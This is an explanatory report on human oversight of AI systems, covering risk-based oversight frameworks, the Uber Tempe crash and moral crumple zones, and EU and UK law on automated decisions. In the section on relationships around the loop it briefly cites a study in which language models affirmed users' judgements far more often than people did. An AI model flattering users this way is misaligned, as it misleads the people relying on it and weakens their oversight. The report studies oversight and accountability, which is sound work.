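| **When** | Continuously | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | At periodic audits and after serious incidents |
| **How they decide** | Own judgement, with fixed rules for critical findings | Governance procedures, such as a safety review board | Formal regulatory and legal procedures |
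| **What they can do** | Override, get a second opinion, escalate | Have the tool retrained, restrict or suspend it, change protocols | Require retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |
| **How they may fail** | Automation bias, alert fatigue, delay under pressure | Late recognition, unclear responsibility, incomplete data | Outdated rules, criteria that lack clinical detail |

Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and its AI tool starts to report bleeds that are not there. A radiologist checks a flagged bleed against the image, overrides the tool and reports the discrepancy. At the monthly review, the safety team finds a cluster of such reports, traces them to the scanner, stops using the tool on that scanner's images and informs the manufacturer. If the tool no longer performs as its approval requires, a regulator can demand retraining.

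A missed bleed is much harder to catch this way. If both the tool and the radiologist overlook it, there is no override to count, and nobody files a report unless the patient gets worse. Most of the signals in the systemic column depend on someone noticing a problem. To find unnoticed misses, the hospital would have to compare readings with later diagnoses or have a second radiologist reread a sample of scans. The template has room for such signals, but the completed example does not list them.

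The example also contains no numerical thresholds. It lists clusters of overrides as a warning sign but doesn't specify how many overrides make a cluster, or how far performance may fall before the hospital suspends the tool. Its real-time overseer is the radiologist who is already using the tool, so nobody else checks an ordinary reading before it takes effect. These choices may be reasonable, but a hospital that copied the example would still have to make most of the difficult decisions itself.

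### Matching oversight to risk

Since no organisation can check every output of every system closely, some frameworks make the form of oversight depend on the risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, base their version partly on an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. They assess a particular use of a system, not the system as such, and rate two things. Model influence is the weight that the output carries in a decision compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is the potential impact of a wrong decision, which depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether anyone would detect the error first. A matrix combines the two ratings. It gives the same result as counting a low rating as 0, a medium one as 1 and a high one as 2, and adding the two numbers:

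| Sum of the two ratings | Level of risk | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | High | Human in command |
| 3 | Medium-high | Human in the loop |
| 2 | Medium | Human in the loop or on the loop |
| 1 | Low-medium | Human on the loop |
| 0 | Low | Human on the loop |

Kandikatla and Radeljić give a human in command the final say over individual decisions and over whether to use the system. Their other two forms of oversight overlap at medium risk, which they assign to a human in the loop while also recommending a human on the loop for "low- to medium-risk applications".

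The CT tool has at least two uses to classify. When it advises a radiologist, its influence is medium because she also has the images and the patient's history. The consequence is high because a missed bleed can be fatal. The matrix rates this combination as medium-high risk, so a radiologist must approve each report. When the tool reorders the queue, its influence is high because nothing else determines the order. If a wrongly delayed patient could die, the risk is high and a person would have to decide the order, which removes much of the benefit of automating it. But the hospital could reduce the consequence by setting a maximum waiting time for every scan. If that lowered it to medium, the risk would be medium-high and a person would only have to approve the order.

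A system's influence is hard to rate because it depends on the oversight that the rating is supposed to determine. If a radiologist carefully reads every scan, the tool has little influence and seems to need less oversight. If the hospital then relaxes her review, the tool's influence rises. It is safer to rate the influence that a system would have without an overseer, or to measure how people actually use it. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This may mean that the officers trusted the system too much or that it was usually right. It would be more informative to know how often they followed its recommendations when these were wrong. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions by itself when people rely heavily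 on its recommendations.

The ratings also leave a lot to judgement. Kandikatla and Radeljić assign a human in the loop to bank loans in their general discussion, but a human in command in their worked example. They rate the influence of a program that schedules patients' appointments as only medium, although it runs largely by itself. Their reason is that it makes no safety-critical decisions, but that justifies a low rating for consequence rather than a lower one for influence. Rating the program's influence as high would make its risk medium, the same as that of a robot mowing an empty, fenced vineyard. On the stricter reading of the overlap, a person would have to approve each of the robot's actions.

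A more serious problem is that the matrix does not account for speed. Kandikatla and Radeljić want a person to confirm, or have strict authority over, a driverless car's safety-critical manoeuvres, such as avoiding a collision. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in every second the person takes to respond. Shneiderman lists anti-lock brakes among the devices that must act without human intervention, even though lives depend on them. The level of risk can determine how much protection people need, but an overseer can provide it only if she has enough time to act.

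### Mistaken assumptions and practical measures

The EDPS approaches oversight through the reasons why it fails. Its paper lists twelve common assumptions that it considers wrong or too optimistic, in three groups:

- About the technology: the system will operate only in the conditions that its designers expected, and it will hand over control in unusual cases.
- About how people and technology interact: automation does not affect human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; overseers have the authority to decide; people and machines work better together; overseers have suitable means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a system's faults.
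- About people: overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

Many of the examples are public failures. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers used a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, often without enough training to interpret the scores. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the first case lacked capability and the second lacked interpretation.

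The EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers enough time, decent working conditions and training that includes examples of the system's failures. Overseers should also be able to override an output without fearing consequences from their employer. The EDPS also recommends clear interfaces and explanations of how the system reached its decisions. Recommending explanations conflicts somewhat with its warning that they can make people rely too much on a system. The EDPS partly resolves this tension by noting that many scholars share Rudin's preference for models that people can follow.

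It also describes ways to check the overseers themselves. Under the four-eyes principle, a second person reviews a critical decision, either after the first or in parallel without knowing the first person's answer. How much this helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Take again the tool that is wrong on 10 of 1,000 outputs and the overseer who catches half of the errors and overrides 5% of the correct outputs, and add a second overseer like her. If their mistakes are independent, the two possible rules have very different effects:

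| Rule | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides alone | 5 | 49.5 |
| Either of two can override | 7.5 | 96.5 |
| Both must agree to override | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Letting either person override the AI suits a hospital that is worried about missed bleeds and can handle many second readings. Requiring both to agree prevents most unnecessary overrides but leaves three-quarters of the errors uncorrected. Two radiologists often overlook the same faint bleed, so letting either override would catch fewer errors than shown in the table.

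Where there are too many outputs to check, overseers can review a sample. The EDPS warns that this finds errors only after they have taken effect and does not protect people whose cases fall outside the sample. A small sample can also miss every error. If a system misreads 10 of 1,000 scans and a hospital rereads 50 of the 1,000 at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the errors is about 60%. The EDPS therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

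An organisation can also plant errors to keep overseers alert. The EDPS gives the example of Threat Image Projection, airport security software that inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images of luggage. Screeners learn immediately whether they found each threat, so the software trains them as well as testing them.

The legal scholar Johann Laux makes the most ambitious proposal, which is that organisations should build distrust of overseers into their rules. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who oversee it, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's mandate, allow challenges in court and publish test results. Rotation and shared decisions may help counter one person's bias. The EDPS cautions that such rules might not work if the organisation's own norms are biased. This is consistent with the Joint Research Centre's finding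 that professionals put their company's interests before fairness.

### What the frameworks specify and what evidence they have

The four main proposals overlap, but each leaves different things for an organisation to work out:

| | Shneiderman | Gaube and colleagues | Kandikatla and Radeljić | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persons** | Users, and supervisors in control centres | Overseers of each kind, with their skills and duties | A reviewer for each example, such as a loan officer | Overseers with training, expertise and fitting intentions |
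| **Information** | Continuous display of the system's state, feedback on each action | Signals for each kind of oversight, and how to interpret them | Little beyond the output and the facts of the case | Confidence scores, reasons and known limitations |
| **Powers** | Reversible actions and manual override | A list of interventions for each kind of oversight | Approve, interrupt or pause, depending on the risk | Override without fear of consequences |
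| **Organisation** | Safety culture and independent review | Procedures, escalation routes and constraints | Governance that changes with the risk | Time, working conditions, second reviewers |
| **Evaluation** | Audit trails and reviews of failures, but no measure of control | Reduced harm as the criterion, without thresholds | Continuous review, without a measure of success | External audits, sampling and a call for standard measures |

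For a hospital that already has the CT tool, the layered template is the most useful starting point because it is the broadest framework and makes gaps visible. It works best together with the other frameworks. Risk ratings help to decide which systems merit a completed template, and the EDPS's assumptions provide a list of objections to test that template against.

The evidence for all four is weak. Shneiderman argues from examples, and his successful examples include lifts, thermostats and digital cameras, whose tasks are far more predictable than reading a head scan. Kandikatla and Radeljić work through three cases on paper but do not test whether their matrix improves oversight. The EDPS draws on real failures and published experiments, including research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. But failures that became public cannot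 show how often oversight works, and most of the recommended measures have not been tested in a comparable way.

Gaube and colleagues applied their template to four cases, including head CT, and judged it by how well it supported structured reflection. It revealed problems, such as a risk in the hiring case that two overseers would each expect the other to handle a problem. But co-authors completed the cases themselves, so the exercise does not show how the template would work in a busy hospital or whether it would make patients safer.

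No published study appears to have measured whether adopting any of these frameworks reduces harm. A group of hospitals could test this by introducing the template at one hospital after another in random order and comparing how many bleeds both the tool and the radiologists missed before and after. Such misses are rare and often discovered late, so the study would need either many hospitals or planted errors, which would be a quicker but less direct measure.

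## Who should do the overseeing, and who answers for failure?

A hospital that fills in an oversight template has to name specific people. The candidates see different parts of the system, and the person who first notices a fault often cannot fix it.

| Role | Can see | Can change | Cannot reasonably be asked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design, training data, test results, faults that customers report | The model, its controls and its stated limits | Notice a wrong output at one site as it happens |
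| Deployer | Local workload, override rates, incidents | Whether and where to use the system, staffing, training, rules | Repair the model, or find faults that the provider conceals |
| Operator | The machine and its surroundings during a run | Its movements, by stopping it or taking over | Stay alert for hours with nothing to do |
| User | One output and the evidence on that case | Whether to act on the output | Detect a pattern across thousands of cases |
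| Independent reviewer | Records from several organisations, usually after a failure | Approvals or standards, or nothing beyond recommendations | Prevent the harm that prompted the review |
| Affected person | Their own circumstances and what happened to them | Wrong facts in their case, sometimes the decision, through an appeal | Monitor a system that they did not choose and may not know about |

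Provider and deployer depend on each other most in dealing with automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some of its causes lie in the system's design, which the provider controls, and others in motivation and organisation, which the deployer controls. For instance, the vineyard robot's manufacturer can make the stop button respond faster, but only the grower can make sure the operator isn't also driving a tractor.

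According to Faas and colleagues, the overseer is usually either a domain expert, who can judge whether an output is right, or an oversight expert, who is trained in how AI systems fail. A domain expert is the better choice when each case includes the evidence needed to check the output, as with a head scan. A tool that predicts bleeds in the next year needs an oversight expert instead.

Independent reviewers often have the most information but are the last to get involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had sensor data and video from inside the car when it wrote *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. The board recommends safety measures but does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

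Affected people may have evidence that the overseers lack. After a scan is read as clear, a patient's worsening headache is sometimes the first sign that both the tool and the radiologist missed a bleed. The patient can only report the headache, so someone else has to connect it to the scan.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame does not always follow this division of control. The nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

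One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but early news coverage focused on the operators' errors.

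Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses because the display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. She also expects crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident, whereas these accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer.

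Elish draws on a few famous accidents and writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The Tempe crash, which was still under investigation when she discussed it, now has a full record of both public blame and legal liability.

### From design choices to a conviction in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when the Uber car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB, Uber had made several choices beforehand that left Herzberg's safety largely dependent on her:

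- The software discarded an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but took her variously for a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not predict her path in time.
- To avoid braking for false alarms, the system held back emergency braking for one second without alerting the operator. If a collision had become unavoidable by then, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard.
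- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because their radar might interfere with its system. Later tests and simulations suggested that they might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, so that it could run more cars.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos.

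Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. According to records, her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers later said the show was only playing, and that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

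The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. They also included Herzberg's crossing of the road and the state's weak oversight of testing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had told the board its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

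The criminal case focused on Vasquez, the backup driver, rather than Uber. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In March 2019 the county attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but her letter gives no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, described in LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second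 employee.

Vasquez fits Elish's concept only in part. She could have braked, so she was partly to blame. If she was watching the show, she had chosen to start it before the car reached a public road, which is worse than letting her mind wander. But the NTSB regards prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had ample warning that its operators were using their phones. Uber paid a settlement and lost its permission to test in Arizona, but no court convicted anyone for the design of the braking or the decision to leave operators alone in the cars.

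### Matching accountability to control

*Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) offers a theory of how to avoid such mismatches. In this theory, a person has control when they understand what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to somebody who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Control enables people to prevent harm, and accountability motivates them to do so.

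The two can come apart in either direction. A person may have to answer for outcomes that she cannot influence, or may control outcomes without having to answer for them. Sometimes one mismatch causes the other, when whoever has control passes the accountability to someone who lacks it. Grote and colleagues therefore want accountability to move from users to developers as systems become harder to control:

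| Type of system | Who controls the outcomes | Who should answer for them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and explainable | Users, if they make the final decision | Users |
| Many parameters, fixed after training | Users in part at best; developers in part, by limiting how the system may be used | Developers |
| Continues to learn in use | Developers in part, through testing, monitoring and strict limits | Developers, or their senior managers if the developers have too little control |

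Each assignment of responsibility is justified only if the people who receive it have the means of control. A user who has no time to question a simple system's advice should not have to answer for the result.

The scheme is less convincing as a guide to individual cases, because control does not depend only on how a model works. If the provider locks the CT tool after training, the scheme places it in the second row and holds its developers accountable for outcomes. But a radiologist who can see the scan has considerable control over each reading, while she would have almost no control over the output of a tool that used the same kind of model to predict next year's bleeds. It would be fairer to divide accountability by what each party could have known and changed. The provider would answer for the tool's error rate, the radiologist for what was visible on the scan, and the hospital for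 how much time she had to read it.

Since an AI system may change through use, Grote and colleagues expect developers and users to keep renegotiating who controls what. They propose that the parties govern the system jointly, share information, try to see each other's point of view and treat accountability for risk as a common norm. In one of their examples, researchers and a public health agency developed a tool for tracing Covid contacts. After long consultation, they chose a model everyone could understand over one that was slightly more accurate but far more complex.

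Grote and colleagues acknowledge that powerful companies have little reason to give up control or accept blame, but hope that a shared norm and the threat to a company's reputation will persuade them. They present these ideas as propositions for others to test. Tempe would be a hard case for their theory because Uber was both developer and employer, so its operators had no separate company to negotiate on their behalf. The theory covers affected people such as Herzberg only indirectly, on the assumption that better alignment will protect them too.

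### Do experts intervene better?

An overseer who has control must still judge when to use it. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested how this judgement varies with experience. They asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels: eleven novices, eleven people with some knowledge of AI and robotics, and five with substantial experience. Everyone watched the same recorded run, in which the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. Each participant could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

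Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to an obstacle. Experienced operators gave it time to recover on its own, and when they stepped in, they steered it away from trouble more consistently. The robot covered more ground after interventions by the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference. In one tunnel, where the robot made its mistake only near the end, it did better alone than with human help.

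Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced operators at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2, although eight participants gave no usable ratings. Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it. This would work when the robot is stuck, but not when it has failed to detect a problem.

The experiment is small, and the analysis seems to treat the 108 interventions as independent even though each person made four, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Waiting also carried little risk in this experiment, because a robot stuck in a tunnel endangers nobody. If a vineyard robot is heading for a picker, a novice who stops it too soon is a better overseer than an expert who waits to see whether it will turn.

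Experience doesn't help someone who isn't looking, either. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a factor in the crash.

### Does a second overseer help?

Before Uber reduced its crews, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. The NTSB concluded that Uber removed a layer of protection when it cut this role. A colleague might have seen Herzberg, and would also have reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

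However, two people do not automatically check each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 1999 in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present. Two people can also work against each other. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the autopilot disconnected, one pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled back. Elish explains that the controls gave neither any sign of what the other was doing. The plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

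The earlier comparison of override rules assumed that a second overseer leaves the first as careful as before. Suppose instead that each would catch half of the errors alone, but relaxes because the other is there and catches only a share *h*. If their mistakes are independent and either can override, together they catch:

1 − (1 − *h*)²

This is still more than half if *h* exceeds about 29%, so a second overseer can be worthwhile even if both become much less careful. If the two tend to miss the same errors, the threshold rises, reaching 50% when their misses coincide completely.

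Giving two overseers separate duties makes it harder for each to assume that the other is watching. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again, made the person in the driver's seat responsible only for watching the road, and trained them to communicate. A new camera system also alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB thought that these measures began to address the problem. But Uber was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop, so its later record can't be used to judge how much the second person contributed.

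### The people around the loop

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the match between one person and one machine. She builds on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that professionals generate expertise through their dealings with others rather than possessing it as something fixed. On this view, overseers would need good relationships with fellow professionals, developers and the people their decisions affect.

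If a radiologist who is unsure about a flag from the CT tool asks a colleague, both may learn that the tool performs poorly on images from the new scanner, and a developer who hears about it can investigate. Banks worries that AI systems will displace such conversations because their outputs look certain. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them.

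That study did not measure oversight, so it supports the argument only indirectly. Relationships can also make oversight worse, as in Poland's employment offices, where the managers who discouraged overrides strongly influenced their advisers. Still, the relational view is useful because an organisation can easily check whether its overseers have anyone to ask and whether anyone replies when they report a fault.

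If an overseer has no such support and no real influence, her main effect may be to make the system look acceptable. *Humanwashing* compares this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The paper criticises the use of "human in the loop" to present a system as favourably as possible without showing what the person achieves. It also notes that some EU rules apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to mention a human without giving details. A nominal overseer whose presence reassured the public may also be blamed if the system fails.

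The charge is easier to make than to prove, since a hospital may appoint an overseer in good faith but give her too little time. *Humanwashing* suggests asking what effect the overseer is supposed to have and what evidence there is of it. A hospital that plants errors in its scans could answer with the share of them she catches.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs enough time for each case, and the work must be something a person can keep paying attention to. Uber required a break after four and a half hours of driving, but Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, so a better rest schedule would not have helped her. People who work at a desk can also have too much to check. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.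 They were helping to train a model rather than overseeing one, but anyone who has to check more than she can read will face the same temptation.

Overseers need the authority to stop the system as well as to correct individual outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that they must know they have this authority. If a safety officer must ask a manager whose targets depend on the CT tool for permission to suspend it, she has less authority than her job description implies.

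Training should prepare overseers for their own lapses as well as for the system's errors. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians stepping into the road. The company added advanced training on distraction only after the crash. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) argues that overseers also need organisational skills and practice in moral deliberation. A radiologist, for example, may have to decide whether a doubtful scan justifies keeping other patients waiting.

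Finally, overseers need protection from reprisal. Like the EDPS, Grote and colleagues want this protection to cover overrides, but it should also cover overseers who admit problems of their own. Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations, but they could be fired for using a phone at the wheel, so an operator who was struggling to pay attention had good reason to keep quiet. More sensibly, the company reminded supervisors a month before the crash that operators who felt fatigued could go home without being disciplined. The same promise could cover operators who can no longer keep their minds on the road.

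## What does the law require, and can compliance be tested?

The EU AI Act will soon require that people who oversee AI systems it classifies as high-risk have training and authority. Article 14 requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to find suitable people and equip them for the work.

### What the design must allow

Under *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, so as to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The system must also give overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the CT tool, design and staffing might contribute to each ability as follows:

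| Ability | Design (provider) | Staffing (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Instructions that describe the tool's weakness with surgical patients | Training on that weakness |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A display that shows the scan before the verdict | Practice with wrong outputs |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A score with a stated meaning | Radiologists who can compare the score with the scan |
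| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override that changes what the ward receives | Managers who do not punish overrides |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control that returns scans to the ordinary queue | Somebody on every shift with permission to use it |

Abilities (a) and (c) concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, so an opaque tool can comply if overseers know where it fails and what its outputs mean.

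Ability (b), remaining aware of automation bias, is unusual among the five because it concerns a state of mind. An authority would struggle to verify awareness, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the duty would be to enforce. Awareness may also have little effect, since the warning in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending study did not make professionals more sceptical. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that Article 14 names. The article does not mention the opposite tendency to override correct outputs, which can do more damage when a system is rarely wrong.

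Abilities (d) and (e) concern causal power. The "safe state" in (e) matters because stopping a system can cause harm. A patient whose insulin pump stops still needs insulin, whereas a hospital can switch off the CT tool and read scans as it did before.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the rule is considered disproportionate, and a false match can be especially harmful in those fields.

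### What the deployer must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at the workplace.

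Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months might be enough for a tool that detects bleeds, but a hospital whose tool predicts bleeds in the next year would need to keep the logs longer, because no one can fully check the predictions until the year is over.

The article sets no maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could therefore give a trained and authorised radiologist more scans than she can read. An authority might object that she lacks the "necessary support", but it would have no caseload limit to cite. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise the Act for giving too little detail on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long a person should do it. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that deployers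 often use an organisational chart as proof that they comply, but a chart does not show whether the people assigned to oversight can do it.

### Dates and technical standards

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

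- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The later date therefore applies to the CT tool, while machinery such as the vineyard robot now follows a separate route. The amendment also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now need only support the development of that knowledge. The amendment did not change the duty to assign competent and trained overseers, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

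Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specifications. If the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products that meet it also meet the legal requirements it covers. No such standard exists yet for human oversight. Older guidance refers to EN 18229-1, which was going to cover logging, transparency and oversight. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft now covers only logging.

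Human oversight has moved to a new draft standard, prEN 18229-3. Public comment on it closed on 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which includes sections on the time available to react, overloaded overseers, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and testing for automation bias. Article 14 leaves these problems open or barely mentions them.

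CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a favourable round of comments. The committee deals with those comments only in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, flaws that experts point out during the comment round may not be fixed until then.

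An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. The comment period for the draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), ended on 16 February 2026. The draft offers guidance to organisations of all kinds, but following it would not by itself create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

### When does a human decision count as one?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU rule that already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view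 and contest the decision.

Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor rating. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court was also concerned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender usually could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would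 have no duty to do so under these rules.

Under the ruling, a person's formal power to decide is not conclusive. But the Court gave no figure for how much reliance on a score is too much, and a high rate of agreement with the score is ambiguous, as it was among the Spanish police officers who used VioGén. If loan officers refuse 95% of applicants with low scores, a bank could find out why by having them decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score. If they refused only 60% of the low-scoring applicants in that sample, the score would account for much of the difference.

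### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and a minister can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

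The Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. People can still make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge a decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so hospitals gain less freedom than lenders.

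The definition of meaningful involvement has become more important because it determines whether the safeguards apply. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's public bodies, says that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. But in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported evidence of inconsistent implementation.

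In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that existing law does not protect people adequately. It criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. It also held that having a human in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This is a demanding standard for a radiologist who sees the tool's output before the scan.

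The committee called for a dedicated AI law and an independent regulator. It also wants prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government can reject these recommendations.

### Should the law rely on overseers at all?

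In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight the policies call for, which challenges the assumption behind all these rules. Green also finds that such policies can legitimise flawed or controversial tools, because an agency can answer objections to a tool by pointing to the person who checks it.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to assess their oversight measures in the technical documentation, but Article 14 does not require them to show experimentally that overseers catch errors.

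The main difficulty with Green's proposal is that some of the evidence comes only from using the tool. A hospital cannot learn how its radiologists will respond to a tool they have never used. A pilot could solve much of this problem if a second radiologist, who does not see the tool's output, also read every scan. The proposal is harder for small organisations to follow, because they may have neither the staff for a pilot nor enough cases to learn anything from one.

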